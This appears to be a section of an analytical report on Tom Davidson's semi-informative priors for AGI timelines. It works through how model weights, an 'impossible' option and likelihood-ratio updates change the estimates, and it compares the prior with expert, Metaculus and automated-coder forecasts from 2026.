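Models with a late start date lose little or no weight, because few failures count against them. Among the versions that count computing power, an aggressive one that counts from 1956 begins with 50% of the weight, level with the calendar-year model, and falls to 23%. The evolution version, which has a late start, also begins at 50% but rises to 55%. This advantage is suspect, because a model can gain it by making no predictions about most of the record.

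### The possibility that AGI never arrives

Every beta prior implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson therefore adds a model in which each trial has no chance of success. Failure is certain under this model, so each year without AGI increases its weight. Here are his results for an initial weight of 20%, using calendar years from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossible at the start of 2021 | AGI by 2036, 20% on impossible | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossible |
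|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the third column, the forecast rises with the first-trial probability until around 1/50, then falls. Someone who starts with a higher probability is so surprised by the failures that they conclude AGI is probably impossible. Davidson finds such a large change of mind implausible, and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

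The bottom rows partly reflect the lack of a slower model. If the forecaster gives 40% to a model starting at 1/10, 40% to one starting at 1/1000 and 20% to impossibility, the weight on impossibility rises only to 32%. The failures shift weight away from quick success, and most of it goes to impossibility only when the forecaster includes no slower model, as with Haldane's law.

The possibility that AI is impossible affects forecasts for distant dates much more than for near ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and an initial 20% weight on impossibility, the probability of AI by 2036, as forecast at the end of 2026, falls from 2.6% to 2.0%, but the median moves from 2395 to about 2725. Once the weight on impossibility passes 50%, there is no median date.

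### Assembling the 8%

Davidson's central estimate combines five ways of counting or forecasting with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. All five use one virtual success. Calendar years and research each get 30%. Computing power also gets 30%, split into 5% for the version converted from research, 10% for the version based on a human lifetime and 15% for the version based on evolution. Davidson sets these weights by intuition.

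The table below reconstructs the calculation. The figures for the start of 2021 assume that the largest training run will cost $1 billion in 2036. The figures for the end of 2026 keep Davidson's initial weights but use the record up to Grok 4 and assume 3.5 more tenfold increases in computing by the end of 2036.

| Model | Initial weight | Weight at start of 2021 | AGI by 2036, from then | Weight at end of 2026 | AGI by 2036, from then |
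|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Research | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 26% | 5.0% |
| Computing, converted from research or based on a lifetime | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Computing, based on evolution | 15% | 18% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **7.4%** | | **4.9%** |

Davidson gives the 2021 result as 7.3% in one place and 7.5% in another, and rounds it to 8% for the headline. Using half a virtual success throughout would lower it to 6.6%.

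The evolution version starts with 15% of the weight but contributes nearly two fifths of the total, and it relies most on evidence the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to have. Without it, the central estimate would be about 5.5% from 2021 and 3.6% from the end of 2026. Those lower figures are better suited to a strict outside view.

These are the inputs behind his low and high estimates.

| | Low | Central | High |
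|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on late start dates | 0% | 15% | 70% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

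In the low estimate, the reweighting makes almost no difference, because the failures had at least a 90% chance under both models that allow for AGI. The 1% comes almost entirely from the low starting probability rather than the decades of failure. The high estimate depends on late start dates as well as optimistic models, because counting failures from 1956 would have reduced the weight on those models.

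The central forecast rises from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, which is only two and a half times the probability over five times as many years. Epoch AI reads intermediate values of about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050 from the same curve. Part of the slowdown comes from the falling chance per trial. The rest comes from Davidson's assumptions that after 2036 the number of researchers will grow by 4.3% a year instead of 11%, and that spending on the largest training run will stop rising. These are crude guesses about the second half of the century, so the forecast for 2100 is less reliable than the one for 2036.

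### Adding the failures up to 2025

Davidson worried that his forecast put too much probability on the next few years. Many people in 2021 thought they could rule out AI arriving that soon by looking at existing systems, and he suggested that they count those years as failures in advance. Doing this for the years up to 2025 lowered his figure for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The two figures imply that his model had given AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2025. The failures therefore removed nearly half of the forecast probability in less than a third of the time, presumably because the model assumed that much of the growth in computing would come early. Those failures were hypothetical in 2021 but have since happened. The reconstruction gives 4.9%, slightly more than his 4.6% even though it includes another year of failure, because it allows for more growth in computing over the next decade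 than he expected.

### Would another distribution change the answer?

Davidson says that switching to another reasonable family of distributions would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He argues that the result depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how strongly failures count and how fast effort grows. If the forecaster keeps those views, particularly the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years, another smooth distribution would give a similar probability for 2021 to 2036. A distribution that singled out those years could give a very different probability, but nobody in 1956 would have had a good reason to choose them. He says this argument isn't conclusive, and that he spent most of his time working within his own framework.

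The claim is easy to test. Each distribution below gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years of 1956.

| Distribution of the total wait | AGI by end of 2036, from the end of 2026 | Median, seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a virtual success | 2.4% | 2342 |
| One virtual success | 2.6% | 2256 |
| Known constant chance | 2.8% | 2197 |
| Uniform over 400 years | 3.0% | 2156 |
| Two parts | 3.4% | 2197 |
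| Log-normal, standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units | 3.9% | 2152 |
| Very many parts | 4.5% | 2156 |
| Normal, standard deviation a third of the median | 4.6% | 2085 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of 0.5 | 5.3% | 2096 |

The claim holds up well. Only the narrowest log-normal reaches a factor of two, and it requires the forecaster to be fairly sure how long AGI will take. Most of the alternatives also give higher forecasts than one virtual success, so any error from Davidson's choice of family probably makes his figure slightly too low. The claim doesn't extend to the medians, which range over more than 250 years.

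But it depends on fixing the chance over 100 years. Davidson describes how fixing it over 500 years instead can give a much lower forecast. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives AGI a 33% chance within 500 years. If a forecaster keeps that 33% fixed while dividing AGI into 100 parts, the chance of AGI by 2036, from the start of 2021, falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%, a factor of 15. This forecaster in effect believes that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough.

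Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident of that, but he allows for it by raising the weight on impossibility. This approximation is fair for 2036, because both views imply almost no chance of AGI by then, but poor for later dates. AGI has about a one in three chance of arriving by 2456 under the 100-part model, and no chance if it is impossible.

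## Updating the prior on evidence about AI progress

A forecast from a semi-informative prior does not depend on how good AI systems have become. Given the same years of research, number of researchers and computing power, Davidson's isolated forecaster would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 5% whether the best AI played mediocre chess or had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is the most serious criticism of the method, and it has become stronger since 2021.

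In 2021, Davidson listed writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research as tasks on which AI was nowhere near human performance. By late 2026, AI systems were resolving dozens of famous open problems in mathematics. Even people who followed the field closely had mostly underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

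Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters because AGI in Davidson's sense would presumably affect employment before long.

### Is the prior useless?

Some critics object that inventions don't have the same chance of success every year. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, but by the late 1870s, after dozens of partly successful designs, somebody was almost bound to make a cheap and durable one. Suppose a forecaster counts failures from 1802, when Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow, and starts with one virtual success and a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. The forecast for 1879, the year of Edison's carbon filament, is then 1 in 376. Anyone who had seen the earlier lamps would have given a much higher figure.

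Defenders reply that much invention is trial and error. Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments, and each may have had a similar chance of working. But that search took up only a short period at the end of a long history, and the prior for AGI has to cover the whole history. Davidson replies that other smooth distributions give similar forecasts for 2036, which answers the objection to assuming a constant chance but doesn't help a forecaster who ignores evidence of progress, such as earlier lamps.

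Other critics say funders give the prior too much weight. They have the impression that funders' AGI timelines are two or three times as long as the typical safety researcher's. They also argue that the prior has already failed, because it did not indicate that machines would soon hold convincing conversations.

The objection about conversation has some merit. If the goal had been to pass the Turing test, the calendar-year prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given a 1.4% chance of success between 2021 and 2025. Davidson can answer that an easier goal needs a higher first-trial probability, but even 1/50 would have given only 4.2%. He concedes that his way of choosing inputs may not be sensitive to small changes in the goal.

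The charge about funders is harder to support from their publications. In 2021, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The prior's central estimate for AGI by 2060 was 13%.

### The defence

Davidson accepts much of the criticism. He says the method isn't useful when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative. For example, forecasters can use Apple's announced date for the next iPhone, and they can extend a steady trend to predict the number of transistors on a chip.

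He offers the prior as a starting point. A forecaster might begin with 5%, then ask whether other evidence justifies raising or lowering it. In 2021 he thought the limits of existing systems justified a lower probability for the next few years, while expert surveys justified a higher one. Economic evidence could support either adjustment. US income per person had grown steadily for 150 years, which counts against a sudden change, but some models of the much longer history of world output predict faster growth this century.

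So the defence depends on how close the evidence about AI comes to being as informative as an announced release date. It is far more informative than it was in 2021, but unlike forecasts of an iPhone release, AI forecasts by people who have studied the evidence still differ by decades.

### Ruling out the near years

The simplest update removes the dates that current systems make unbelievable, as Davidson did with the years to 2025 to get his 4.6%. Suppose someone is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2030. If F(Y) is the probability of AGI by the end of year Y, the new probability for 2036 is

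(F(2036) − F(2029))/(1 − F(2029)).

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 2.6% to 1.8%. The chance by 2100 falls only from 16.7% to 16.0%.

According to Davidson, the number of years to rule out depends on how far systems are from AGI, how fast and how steadily they are improving, and how confident the forecaster is in these judgments. A forecaster who isn't certain can discount the near years instead of removing them. For example, if current systems seem five times less likely if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives later, the forecaster cuts the probability of AGI arriving in those three years to a fifth and rescales the rest. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2.0%.

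This method can only lower the forecast probability of AGI by a fixed date, and it is easy to abuse. Someone who ruled out AGI within five years on every New Year's Day since 1956 would not yet have been proved wrong. If they kept doing so, they would be wrong on each of the last five New Year's Days before AGI arrives.

### Multiplying by a likelihood ratio

Evidence can also raise a forecast. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036, divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, which can be converted back to a probability. For example, a probability of 4.6% is odds of 0.046/0.954, or 0.048. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 0.96, which is a probability of 49%.

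The columns below start from the calendar-year prior, from Davidson's 4.6% and from the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 2.6% | Starting at 4.6% | Starting at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 13% | 30% |
| 10 | 21% | 33% | 59% |
| 20 | 35% | 49% | 74% |
| 100 | 73% | 83% | 93% |

The starting point still matters a great deal at a ratio of 20, where the forecasts run from 35% to 74%.

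A ratio of 20 is also a strong assumption. The evidence can't have more than a 100% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2036, so a ratio of 20 means it had at most a 5% chance of appearing if AGI doesn't. If the evidence is that AI had reached at least its actual level by the end of 2026, this implies that AI would have got that far in at most one in twenty of the possible histories without AGI by 2036. Anyone who thinks AI could quite easily reach today's level and then stall for ten years should use a much smaller ratio.

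The prior limits overconfidence in both directions because moving far from it requires strong evidence. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 90% requires evidence about 190 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. Lowering it to 0.1% requires evidence 48 times more likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then than if it does. People who hold either view may have such evidence, but they should be able to say what it is. Seventy years of failure to build AGI can't justify the lower figure, since the prior already includes them.

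A single ratio also gives 2037 and the year 4000 the same weight, because both count as "not by 2036". Evidence that favours 2035 surely favours 2040 as well. The next table weights each period separately, using invented weights and the calendar-year prior.

| AGI arrives | Before the evidence | Relative chance of the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2036 | 2.6% | 20 | 26% |
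| 2037 to 2060 | 5.8% | 10 | 29% |
| After 2060, or never | 91.6% | 1 | 45% |

The median moves from 2395 to 2056, so evidence much weaker than proof can easily overturn a median centuries away.

### Where a ratio could come from

There is no direct data on how likely today's AI capabilities would be if AGI were 50 years away, so a defensible likelihood ratio needs a model that links a measured trend to the arrival of AGI. The model has to specify the level at which AGI arrives and estimate how often such trends stall.

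The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains a small model with the first two. It forecasts the automated coder, which is a narrower goal than AGI. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, the event needs an uplift of U and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

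d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months per doubling. These inputs imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

The forecast date is sensitive to disputed numbers. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which moves it to September 2027. If each doubling takes a year instead of five months, the date is late 2030.

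The group's older method used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The forecasters say it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new data showed faster growth. But Kokotajlo had also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

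All the group's methods now give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the methods didn't rely on the same few AI systems and the same people's judgement. To get a likelihood ratio for AGI from this work, a forecaster would still have to estimate how often such a trend stalls before reaching the required level, and how long AGI would take to arrive after an automated coder.

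### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting is a particular risk when the prior already includes growth in computing power. Suppose someone looks at how far AI has come, including the growth in computing, and decides on a ratio of 20. That ratio raises the calendar-year prior from 2.6% to 35%. It also raises the weighted average of models from 4.9% to 51%, but part of that increase comes from counting the growth in computing twice.

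To correct for this, the forecaster should take the growth in computing as given when setting the ratio, and ask how surprising today's systems would be to someone who already knew that the largest known training run had grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3. If that person would have expected much of the progress, the ratio should be well below 20. Progress that computing can't explain, such as unexpectedly good algorithms, can still count in full.

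Experts have become more optimistic because they saw AI improve, so a forecaster who updates on the improvement and then on the experts' forecasts counts much of the same evidence twice. The lack of AGI so far can also count twice, first as 70 failures and then as the observation that current systems fall short. The second observation adds only how far short they fall.

### How Karnofsky and Epoch AI used the prior

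Karnofsky used the prior to answer people who found his forecasts too wild to take seriously. He suggested that people usually react this way because some simple way of looking at the question makes the forecasts seem very unlikely, and so places a burden of proof on them. For example, the burden would be heavy if people had tried and failed to build such AI for thousands of years.

Karnofsky's forecasts were for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, a standard he thought AGI would meet. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The prior's central figures for the same years were 8%, 13% and 20%. He called these lower than his own but "not much lower", and concluded that there was no enormous burden of proof.

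Likelihood ratios measure how heavy the burden was. Moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.7, and moving from 20% to two thirds takes a ratio of 8. These ratios are modest, so his conclusion holds for the central figures. Starting from Davidson's low estimates of 3% by 2060 and 5% by 2100, reaching the same probabilities would take ratios of 32 and 38, so whether the burden was light depended on the first-trial probability.

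In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed five models of AI timelines and asked eight of its staff how far they trusted each one. Their average weights were:

| Model | Average weight | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
| Counting the insights AI needs | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |
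| Copying a human brain in software | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |

Cotra's model uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need, then forecasts when someone could afford it. The eight staff members gave semi-informative priors weights from 0.08 to 0.50. Two trusted these priors more than Cotra's model, and one trusted both equally.

These weights affect the answer considerably. A direct average of the table gives a 51% chance by 2100 (Epoch AI, which fitted curves to the forecasts first, got 54%). Removing the semi-informative prior and scaling up the other weights raises the direct average to 63%.

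Averaging a prior with a better-informed forecast, however, differs from updating it. If the informed forecast is sound, it should replace the prior, and averaging moves the answer back towards the prior. Averaging makes sense if the weight on the prior is the probability that the informed model is uninformative. For example, a forecaster who has a trend model that gives 90% by 2036, and who sees a 50% chance that the model is uninformative, could combine it with the prior's 4.9% to get 47%.

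Epoch AI also reviewed forecasts based on judgement rather than an explicit model. The weighted average of these forecasts had a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. Epoch AI thinks much of this gap came from forecasters considering recent progress in AI, evidence that Davidson left out.

### The forecasts of 2026

By 2026 most published forecasts were far earlier than the prior, but they were forecasts of different things.

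The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of LEAP, a standing panel. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. This cost limit is looser than Davidson's, but respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it first does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to about 2057. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, also gave 80% and had a median of 2047.

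The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than the choice of respondents does. AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 when two milestones would arrive, assuming that science continues without disruption. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. The two are nearly equivalent because occupations consist of tasks, yet the researchers forecast full automation of labor 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence.

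In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts, was that AGI would arrive in 2039. The typical forecast wait has since shortened to about five years.

Ord, who wrote on the Lindy effect, made a personal forecast in 2026 for transformative AI. He roughly means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

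| Forecast | Made | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior, 1/300 | End of 2026 | AGI in Davidson's sense | 2395 | 2067 to 5347 (10–90%) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | AGI | 2039 | 2025 to 2193 (10–90%) |
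| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 (25–75%) |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (10–90%) |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (10–90%) |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (10–90%) |
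| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2029 to 2126 (10–90%) |

The automated-coder forecasts should give earlier dates than the others because they assume the fastest feasible development, and because an AI that replaces programmers might still fall short of AGI.

Several of these forecasts predate the autumn's results in mathematics. The LEAP experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. During the survey, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. That suggests the panel might give earlier dates today, although its definition of AGI requires more than doing well on software tasks.

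Comparing these forecasts with the prior's 4.9% for 2036 gives the likelihood ratio each implies. The LEAP experts put AGI by 2039 at about 20%, so their ratio for 2036 is below 5. Ord's ratio is a little below 20. Kokotajlo also gives a 76% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2037, which implies a ratio of about 60. These ratios are only approximate because the forecasts are for different events. Still, people who have seen largely the same evidence differ more than tenfold in how strongly they think it supports AGI by 2036.

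### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks forecasts should take this disagreement into account. Well-informed people differ by decades, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to be confident that most of them are wrong. Individual forecasters' ranges are also wide. In the expert-level forecast just mentioned, Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, has a median of 2030 but gives a one in ten chance to a date after about 2050.

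Ord concludes that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and plan for the whole range. Kokotajlo's forecast puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord also defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

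Some people accept the broad range but still think most work should aim at early arrival. They argue that fewer people are working on the problem now, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for a world like today's. The disagreement is about how much more good work aimed at early arrival does. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, work that helps only in that case must do four times as much good when it helps to match work that helps only if AI arrives later. That is quite possible for some safety research but much less likely for, say, training new researchers.

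Expert disagreement is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Experts read the same results and talk to each other, so the spread of their views may understate the real uncertainty. Some of the spread also comes from differing definitions, as the researchers' answers about tasks and occupations show. Even so, Ord is right that a single year is a poor basis for planning. Because he has taken a great deal of evidence about AI into account, his broad range spans only about a century, compared with more than three thousand years for the prior.

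### When the prior still matters

The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. A likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 2, for example, would leave a forecast that starts at 4.6% between 2.4% and 8.8%. It was reasonable to consider the evidence about AGI this weak in 2021, but that view is hard to defend now.

The prior also matters if a trend breaks. Lifland's 90% date for an automated coder is four decades after his median, and a model of doubling uplift gives no way to spread probability over those decades once the doubling stops. The LEAP experts gave a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100, but their forecast doesn't show how much of that is for agreement in the next century and how much is for never. The calendar-year prior gives a median of 2543 if AGI hasn't arrived by 2100. Few people would rely on that date, but the long tail is a useful reminder that a failed trend may not resume soon.

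Outside AI, the prior is most useful for events whose approach nobody can measure, such as Davidson's example of a socialist revolution in the United States. A revolution may have warning signs, but no agreed scale shows how far along it is, so a forecaster may have little to go on besides the number of years without one and the record of comparable countries. Davidson also considers how to keep the method from giving too much probability to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. For these, the forecaster should use a much lower first-trial probability and an earlier start date, give more weight to the event being impossible, and allow for the fact that hardly anyone is still trying.
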